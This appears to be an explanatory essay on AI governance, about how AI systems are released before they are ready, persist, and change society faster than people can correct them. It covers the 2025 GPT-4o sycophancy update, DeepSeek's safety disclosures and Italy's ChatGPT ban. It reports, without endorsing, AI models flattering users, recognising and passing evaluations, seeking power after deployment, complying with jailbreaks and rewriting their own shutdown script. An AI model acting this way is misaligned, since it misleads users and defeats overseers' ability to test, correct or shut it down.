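# Releasing AI systems before they are ready: persistence and rapid, unpredictable social change

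## The scenario and its terms

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to let others use it, and they usually decide with incomplete evidence about how it will behave. One risk scenario in AI governance starts from that decision. A company releases a system too early, the system proves hard to take back, and society changes around it before anyone understands what is happening. The scenario consists of four claims:

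1. A developer releases an AI system before anyone has good grounds to trust it.
2. The system, or some consequence of it, stays after people with good reason want it gone.
3. Its effects spread faster than people can notice and correct them.
4. Nobody foresaw those effects well enough to prevent them.

The scenario has no recognised founding text. Its four claims come from separate works on technology policy, societal risks from AI and human extinction, which address different worries. Some of the claims can also be true when others are false. For example, a company might rush out a faulty phone assistant that millions of people try and then abandon within a month. That system was released early and spread fast, but it did not persist. Since the full scenario needs all four claims, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them, and good evidence that companies hurry their releases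 lends little support to the other three.

### Models, systems and release

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. The models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights, but the weights fit in a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. An AI system is a model plus everything around it in use, such as the chat window, the developer's standing instructions, the output filters and the tools the model can operate.

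A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a partner, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can alter it, limit it or cut off access. Anyone can download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and can run it where no one is monitoring. Open weights also greatly benefit researchers and firms with little money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose lead writers are Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. If that gap holds, capabilities that developers can switch off today will be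 available within about a year in open-weight models that nobody can recall.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, with little human involvement. Because an agent can delete files or send payments itself, people have less time to step in than they do with a chatbot, whose bad advice has no effect until someone follows it.

Release means any step that lets people outside the developer use a system. A developer can open a hosted model to the public, publish a model's weights, or replace the model behind an existing product. Replacement is easy to overlook because there may be no launch. It gives the installed base, meaning the people and organisations already using the product, a different system that they did not choose.

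An AI system is unready if its developer releases it without adequate evidence that it will behave acceptably in the conditions and at the scale of its use. Because the term describes the state of the evidence, an unready system may still turn out to be harmless.

### Bigger than expected, worse than expected

Scale is part of that definition because a system can do well in a trial with a few thousand people and badly once half a generation uses it. *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, gives this possibility its own category. It sorts harms with a decision tree, a method safety engineers use to trace every way a machine can fail. If no unified group built the technology, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility, as in the 2010 "flash crash" of the US stock market or the paper's story of a "production web" of automated companies. If one group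 did build it, the category depends on what that group expected. The harm is "bigger than expected" if the creators expected no major effect on society, and "worse than expected" if they expected a major effect but no substantial risk. The remaining categories cover creators who anticipate harm and go ahead anyway, and criminals and states that intend it.

In the main story of a harm bigger than expected, a developer builds a chatbot to help people talk about stress in their personal lives. In a six-month beta test, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so the developer releases a free open-source version that people can download and run without an internet connection. It goes viral, and eventually over 50% of adults aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The bot often advises people to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress, and many begin to think about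 quitting a job or dropping out of college. Ordinarily the thought would pass, but their friends have had the same advice from the bot and are thinking the same thing, which makes leaving feel socially acceptable. Whole groups of friends leave work or school together, public education suffers and unemployment rises.

The beta test in this story was honest and reasonably long, but it recruited individuals, and the harm arose in groups of friends. It could have run for another year without finding the problem. Critch and Russell conclude that the right behaviour for a system depends on how many copies of it are running. A bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies doing the same would make the park terribly crowded.

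The story is fiction, so it can show that such a path is coherent but not how likely it is. Some of its steps are also more convincing than others. The software plainly persists, since nobody can collect the downloaded copies. Its effects may not last, because colleges would notice the missing students within a term, and a student who left could often enrol again.

The worse-than-expected story has the opposite pattern. A technology company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts emails and privately explains each draft to the user. The software learns from whether people send its drafts, and nervous people send more of them, so its explanations gradually come to dwell on how the other person might take offence. Users become anxious and distrustful, and years pass before everyone notices the pattern. The company could presumably withdraw the feature at any time, but by then users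 are already distrustful. The detection lag, which is the time between when a harm starts and when someone able to act notices it, is long here because the company measured how much people used the feature but never asked them how they felt about their email.

An early release can also move a harm from one of these categories to another. If employees warn that the evidence is thin and the company releases the system anyway because a rival is about to launch, the harm no longer surprises the system's creators and falls under what Critch and Russell call "willful indifference".

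### What persists, and what nobody can undo

Persistence means that a released system or its effects remain after someone with good reason wants them gone. In the advice-bot story, the system itself persists. A hosted system can also persist if its owner keeps it running despite other people's objections.

A system can also persist because people rely on it, even when its owner is able to switch it off. Electricity is the extreme case. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observe in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that an attempt to eliminate it now would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and international trade depend on it. A milder case would be a firm that has let go of the staff who knew how to do the work without the software.

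An AI system's effects can also outlast the system and its use. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a social media company generates a large volume of artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the text leaks. Deleting the generator would not help, because people who want to stir up hatred already have the text. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the real example of nuclear weapons, which changed how great powers weigh going to war, a change that lasts longer than any particular bomb.

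Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define a very strong form of persistence. Following Verbruggen, they call a change irreversible when its effects last a long time, nobody can reverse it except perhaps at enormous cost, and what it creates, destroys or damages is irreplaceable. Because it is hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, they settle for "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could reverse the change with the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it has occurred.

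The definition refers to a particular time, so a change can stop being practically irreversible when knowledge improves, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's highest category of transformative AI includes systems that reverse trends people had thought permanent. A change can also qualify because people lack the will to reverse it, so the definition seems to include changes that everyone could undo together but that no one can organise people to undo. The change need not be bad or large. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's harmless example of lock-in, a related idea in which wide use makes it extremely hard to change paths, is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Calling a change practically irreversible is hard to justify, because it means claiming that every motivated group would fail to reverse it. In the first few years after a release, there is rarely enough evidence to distinguish such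 a change from one that is merely difficult to reverse.

A system can end up in this category even if it is not powerful when it is released. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a sequence of deployment events. The first, a transformative deployment event, happens when someone deploys a transformative technology or when a technology already in deployment becomes transformative, which roughly means that it changes the world as much as humanity has so far. The second is the arrival of prepotent AI, which is both transformative and unstoppable, meaning that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to. The last is the arrival of AI whose effects humans cannot survive. People may still be able to reverse the change after the first event, but after the second they may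 at best be able to steer it. Each event can occur long after the original release.

Critch and Krueger wrote about human extinction and judged that deploying the AI of 2020 posed no such risk. They call a system "unstoppable" only if people could not stop it even when they all agreed with one another, which is a much stricter standard than practical irreversibility. But their point about timing applies to much smaller cases. A system that was safe enough for ten thousand users can later gain new tools, many more users and other software that depends on it. A check done only at release would miss the moment when the system became hard to stop.

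They also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. To correct such a machine, people need information as well as power, and the information may come late.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge generalized that problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and can change it. In its early years they can change it easily but do not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are apparent, but control "has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could readily have altered its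 design and use, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to air quality. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but the car is very hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it and changing one requires changing many.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the effects of a technology become evident only as people build it, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, and that this embedding also makes the technology hard to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the problem worse, because companies deploy it continuously in critical settings where people may recognise the damage only after much of it has happened. Governments face a closely related problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench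 rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they leave society exposed.

AI does not fit the car example well, however. The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user at once, which no carmaker could do with cars already on the road, so control may stay easy for longer than Collingridge's account suggests. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can no longer recall it, even though no one depends on it yet.

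Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He thought prediction was futile and favored decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly, and where discovering and fixing it takes little effort or money. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they would not depend on any one of them.

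Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on this without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If prediction is impossible, nobody can apply Collingridge's advice. Croy thinks prediction is possible in degrees. For example, forecasters could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than anyone could about the car in 1908. He ends with the more modest recommendation that developers include some easily corrected options among the alternatives they pursue.

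I find no reason in Collingridge's argument to reject Croy's correction, and the correction changes what the dilemma implies for AI. People can learn about a system's harms from use, by releasing it and watching what happens, or before release, through tests and research that need no public use. The dilemma is severe if nearly all the important learning comes from use. The more people can learn before release, the weaker the dilemma becomes and the more valuable it is to wait.

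### What would make each claim false

The claim that AI systems are released before they are ready would be false if developers stated in advance what evidence a release requires, released only systems that met that standard, and used tests that predicted reasonably well how systems behave in public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. This supports the claim in general but does not establish whether any particular system was released too early. What happens after release does not establish that either, because a well-tested system can still cause harm and a barely tested one may, by luck, cause none.

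The claim about persistence is harder to refute because the system, people's reliance on it and its effects can each persist without the others. Someone would have to show that the developer or a public authority can remove the system, that users can return to their old methods or find a substitute without too much difficulty or expense, and that the effects then fade. A developer's ability to switch off a hosted model shows only that the system can be removed.

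The speed of social change matters only relative to how quickly people can correct the harm it causes. Let *d* be the detection lag, *c* the time people then need to agree on a remedy and carry it out, and *T* the time from the start of the harm until it is serious and widespread. The claim is true when *d* + *c* is greater than *T*. Suppose a harm would take twelve months to become serious and widespread, someone able to act notices it after three months, and a remedy takes two more. The claim is then false, even if the product reached a hundred million people in its first week. Adoption figures alone therefore cannot establish the claim.

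The claim about foresight is false if someone described the effect before release in enough detail for the developer to act on it. A memo predicting that friends who use the same advice bot will reinforce one another's decisions to drop out would be detailed enough, unlike a general warning that AI may disrupt education. If the developer had ignored such a memo, better forecasting would not have prevented the harm.

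## Why AI systems are released before they are ready

Companies sometimes ignore warnings and release AI systems before they are ready because they stand to gain from it. In other cases, their tests don't detect a problem, so they receive no warning. Anyone who wants to prevent early releases needs to know the cause, because better tests won't stop a company from rushing. Even a company in no hurry can release a system with a defect that nobody tested for.

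### Rivals, early revenue and harm to outsiders

Competition can push even a cautious company into an early release. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, explains how. Work on making a system safe takes time away from making it more capable. A company that would test for another three months if its lead were secure may stop early when a rival is close behind. The rival then has a reason to shorten its own tests, which puts more pressure on the first company, until each has either accepted more risk or dropped out.

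There is good evidence that AI companies feel this pressure. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that competition had never been so intense. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Within weeks OpenAI also declared a "code red" over Google's new Gemini 3 model, according to *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. But neither alarm shows that OpenAI then skipped or shortened a test.

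Revenue can also come before the harm, or at least before the company can see the harm. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its leaders began receiving odd emails from users in March 2025. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

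A company can see its usage figures the next morning, but these cases took months to become known. The cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the usage figures by saying that people return to a product because it is useful. Even so, a company that measures use every day but does not measure distress will tend to see more reasons to release a product than to wait.

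Some of the harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. Suppose a company gains *b* by releasing now instead of testing for longer. Let *p* be the probability that the early release causes a harm which more testing would have prevented, *h* the total cost of that harm, and *s* the share of that cost the company bears. A company that counts only its own money will release when *b* is greater than *s* × *p* × *h*. If *b* is $10 million, *p* is 5%, *h* is $1 billion and *s* is 10%, the company expects to pay $5 million, so it releases. The expected harm to society is $50 million, which exceeds the total benefit even if users gain another $10 million from having the product early. These numbers are invented, but economists have a formal result in which firms also adopt a risky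 technology too early.

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The DeepSeek models complied with requests for phishing messages, malware instructions and other restricted material in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by more than 1,000% since January, but that was before CAISI published its results, so the growth does not show that users knew about the weakness and downloaded the models anyway. The person who receives a phishing email is usually not the person who downloaded the model, so the downloader has little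 reason to switch to a safer one.

Courts can make developers pay for some of the harm their systems cause. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Courts can do much less about an open-weight model if nobody can establish which model a criminal used.

### Useful systems that look well behaved

Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy an AI system that could endanger them too. He considers future systems that outperform the best humans at work such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He worries that some of these systems will behave well in many situations but would seek power nobody meant them to have in some situations they encounter after deployment. He calls such systems misaligned.

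A developer may deploy a misaligned system without knowing it. Tests cover only some of the situations that will arise in public use, and the world keeps changing after release. Nobody understands a trained AI model well enough to predict its behaviour in untested situations the way an engineer can use physics to predict how a bridge will behave under an untested load. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise a test and behave well to pass it, because deployment would give it more influence.

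Tests of current models already have a milder version of that problem. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model in October 2026. It warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. If a model recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, even if it isn't scheming to pass.

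Developers may also suspect the danger and go ahead anyway. They may want profit, power or prestige, hope to cure diseases, or fear that someone else will deploy a comparable system first. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system can deliver some of these rewards for a while before it does any harm, and that its owner may expect to contain any problems.

He illustrates the pull with a story about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. Scientists keep them in a laboratory, where the chimps solve problems in return for food and entertainment. Then a pandemic starts, and everyone knows the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. Other people want their help to win a Senate race or a war, and those who refuse to use them lose to those who do. Each use gives the chimps a little more influence and more chances to take power.

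The number of developers facing the choice also matters. Suppose 20 developers can each build such a system, and each has a 95% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one releases it. Real developers do not decide independently, since they learn from one another's accidents and may face the same laws. That could make restraint more common or lead them all to make the same mistake.

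The best reply to this argument, which Carlsmith makes himself, is that dangerous products are bad business. If nobody could build planes that stayed in the air, people would stop flying. If household robots kept killing cats, their makers would struggle to sell them. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Such an accident is also a warning to the rest of the industry, and company leaders have their own lives and families to protect. Drug companies also race to be first, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market punish those who do.

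Carlsmith accepts that these pressures will keep obviously useless or badly behaved systems off the market, but he worries about the systems that get through. The reply is strong for planes because passengers hate crashes and everyone notices them. It is much weaker if customers like the defect, or if the harm is spread among people who never hear about each other's experiences. OpenAI released a model with a defect of that kind in April 2025.

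### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The case bears on only one part of Carlsmith's argument, that a useful system which does well in tests can reach the public with a serious defect. The update was nothing like the power-seeking agent he describes.

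The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the company made before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
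| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to experienced staff | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| User trial | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy | No test in the release process | None |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because the testers were uneasy. The company released it because the trial users had responded well, and soon described that decision as "the wrong call".

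The flattery came from training. In the last stage of training, a model writes many responses, reward signals rate them, and the training program makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

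In the user trial, OpenAI then judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to cause the defect. Flattery was therefore likely to register as an improvement. A trial with ten times as many people would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

OpenAI could have found the sycophancy problem before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related issues, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

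OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, users' complaints about absurd flattery had made it clear that something was wrong. One user had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model had said the idea had potential. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days and correction about two more. OpenAI could act this fast because it hosts the model and because the flattery was crude enough that users ridiculed it.

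Afterwards the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

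The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI withdrew the worst version after users complained, but hundreds of millions of people then used a version with a less obvious form of the same defect. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and which outside psychiatrists judged better at detecting mental health problems. The "Code Orange" message, sent two months later, included the complaint that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users.

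The two sides also disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, managers set aside a specific objection, whereas OpenAI's account implies that they had only a vague feeling to weigh against good numbers.

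A vague feeling can be hard to act on. Staff may well have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. Neither account includes how often that happened, so it is impossible to tell whether the unease was a reliable signal or one of many false alarms. Objectors inside OpenAI have not always lost. In 2020 some staff argued that it was risky to let Replika, an app for making AI companions, use the company's technology, while others thought adults should be free to decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

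### DeepSeek V3.2 and its missing safety results

OpenAI published enough about its checks for outsiders to see what it had left out. DeepSeek published much less about V3.2, an open-weight model it released in December 2025. That week, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer pointed out that the model's release documents did not mention safety testing. The technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), compares the model with systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in its main results table. The table's 19 rows cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, search and the use of software tools, and none covers safety.

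Hashim thought that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. He objected because some later model will be dangerous, and its developer needs to find that out before publishing the weights. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run safety tests without publishing the results.

Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek tested V3.2 thoroughly and published nothing, or ran no tests at all. If it ran no tests, the model was unready. Thorough testing may have given DeepSeek adequate evidence for the release, in which case its fault was failing to publish it.

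DeepSeek's publications about other models do not settle the matter. Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models* reports that the company had already tested an earlier model, R1, and that the results, published in *Nature*, showed open models to be particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's own papers put its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from other companies. DeepSeek therefore knew how to run such tests and had been willing to publish unflattering results. It also states in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but the document does not specify which model it tested or what it found.

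DeepSeek does not appear to have published safety results for V3.2 since. This is not unusual among Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models (3.6%) that nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only nine of the models had results available by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

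These percentages probably overstate the gap. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. One tested model with five untested variants would therefore count as one release out of six. The firm also gave no comparable figure for American developers, and it measured what companies disclosed rather than what they tested.

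On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that should make future releases easier to judge. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must state in each new model's documents which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. The company will also test each model without the safety filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. A week or so earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without such filters and in 12% with them. But DeepSeek did not commit to publishing the full safety analyses of its most capable models, so outsiders may still have to trust the company on the most important results.

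DeepSeek's policy also depends on what its competitors release. The company will compare each model with the strongest open-weight model already available in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. If the new model is weaker in one of these areas, it needs only the standard procedure for that area. This is reasonable up to a point, because a weaker model gives criminals little that they could not already download. But each time any company releases a stronger open-weight model, the next model can be more capable and still need only the standard procedure. If several developers adopted the same rule, one careless release could loosen the standard for all of them.

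### Releases held back in 2026

Companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition. OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported that September, and Anthropic's own pause came in November. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek's policy also allows it to keep the weights of its strongest models private, although the company has not yet named a model it will withhold. OpenAI had rivals close behind it both when it launched the flattering update in April 2025 and when it shelved Astra, but it had test results to act on only with Astra. Before the April update, its numbers were good and some testers were uneasy.

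## How a released system stays in use

A company that releases an AI system too early can try to withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. Withdrawal is harder when other people have copies of the system, when organisations depend on it, or when users are attached to it. It is also harder when people have lost the skills to work without the system, or when it runs unattended on computers its developer does not control. These five cases differ in who could remove the system and how difficult or disruptive removal would be.

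### Copies that nobody can collect

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model from 2022 that turns written descriptions into images. The company Runway published it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Its page there received about 11,200 likes before Runway took it down.

The model stayed available anyway. One user re-uploaded the weights as an archive on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page, and another user's 15.2-gigabyte backup is on the site's *sd1.5backup* page. In the forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone who wanted to train the model further reported that they could no longer open the original page, and the reply directed them to another page with the same content. Developers have also built on the copies. One converted a re-uploaded copy to work with a different software library and published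 the result on Hugging Face's *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* page. That version is about 3.6 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

Each copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 works without Runway, and making another costs almost nothing. Hugging Face could delete the copies on its own site, but not those on private computers. To eliminate the model, a government would have to find every copy and make its owner delete it, and nobody has a list of the owners. Its release is therefore about as hard to reverse as a software release can be.

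Any defect in the weights stays in every copy. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains that developers cannot patch weaknesses in an open-weight model once other people are running it. A developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the defect will keep the old one.

Most other users eventually move on. The archive page describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations out of date. DeepInfra, which runs models for customers on its own computers, says on its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page that it replaced the model because few people were using it, and that it now sends requests for it to a different one. The surviving copies show that a model can remain available after it is withdrawn, but not that many people still use it. Even a few users can do serious harm if a model is dangerous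 enough.

### The production web and Italy's ChatGPT ban

Critch and Russell take reliance by organisations to an extreme in their story about a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human workers. The story has four steps:

1. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works well, and firms in nearly every industry adopt it. Goods become cheaper, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country.
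2. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work, and other software and robots learn to do most other jobs. Automated companies make deals faster and prefer to deal with one another. Firms that keep their human workers fall behind until they automate or close.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow the process down, or by how much. Auditors learn little because the automated companies keep few records that a person can follow.
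4. Automated builders, utilities, freight companies and factories now supply one another with everything they need. They no longer gain anything by protecting people, and they begin to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In Critch and Russell's scenario, people come to rely on automated companies for their basic needs. At best, they organise a shutdown and then live through decades of economic disruption, shortages and possibly famine. At worst, humanity dies out before it can organise a defence. Critch and Russell compare the companies to the oil industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

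The first two steps resemble ordinary business, and some evidence suggests that people are handing over control in finance. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let AI systems make transactions, such as transfers and trades, instead of only reading data. The listings do not show how many companies use these tools or how much money passes through them.

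The last step is much harder to believe, because governments control land, water and electricity supplies and would have to let the companies keep taking them long after the damage was obvious. In the story, the explanation is that people by then can't live without the companies. Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT offers one way to see how much people depend on a system.

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Researchers measured the ban's effect by comparing programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries where ChatGPT was still available. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

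*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a study of just over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France, reports the most dramatic result, a 50% drop in output. The drop was only in releases of finished versions of programs, and only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2% over the first two business days of the ban. The sample included roughly 960 such programmers in Italy, so about a dozen fewer published a release each day. With numbers this small, the true drop could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Their overall activity did not change measurably, and over the next three business days there was no detectable difference in releases either.

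A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Overall output did not change significantly, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 4%. Italian programmers did resolve fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, although this effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these programmers faulty code that took time to fix, but they could not rule out that it had been distracting them.

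Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for much longer, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They found that when Italians lost access to ChatGPT, their output fell by 6.4% and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. They think a few days is too short to see the full effect, because software projects go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. They also found that less experienced programmers gained the most output from ChatGPT, which conflicts with the earlier study.

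The longer study is the better guide to the effect of losing ChatGPT for a month. A 6.4% fall in output would matter to a software company, but the company would survive it. Italians also kept some access. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban. Use of a hard-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9% that week. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether workarounds had distorted their results and concluded that the effect was small. Programmers could also keep using rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology.

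Italy's ban on ChatGPT was an easy test of dependence because the system was only four months old, and the programmers who lost it had all worked without it the previous autumn. In the production web scenario, companies spend years replacing their staff, so no one is left to take the work back. The Italian results are good evidence that millions of people can start using a system without quickly becoming dependent on it. They are much weaker evidence of how a ban would affect a company that had reorganised around AI.

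The ban also showed that the developer of a hosted model can remove it more completely than a regulator can. The regulator cut off most ordinary access in a day, with modest resources, but could not stop determined users from getting around the block. OpenAI could have shut down the service for everyone, including people using VPNs.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also keep a system in use because they like it. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for GPT-4o back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got it back, and that some users had become attached to its agreeable manner.

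OpenAI (2026) gives two reasons for restoring GPT-4o. Some subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The need for more time fades as people adapt, but attachment to a model's personality may last longer, because a replacement can feel unfamiliar even if it is better at every task.

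On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time, on 13 February. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune three days before the deadline. This time OpenAI removed the model on the planned date, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. The first protest had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months.

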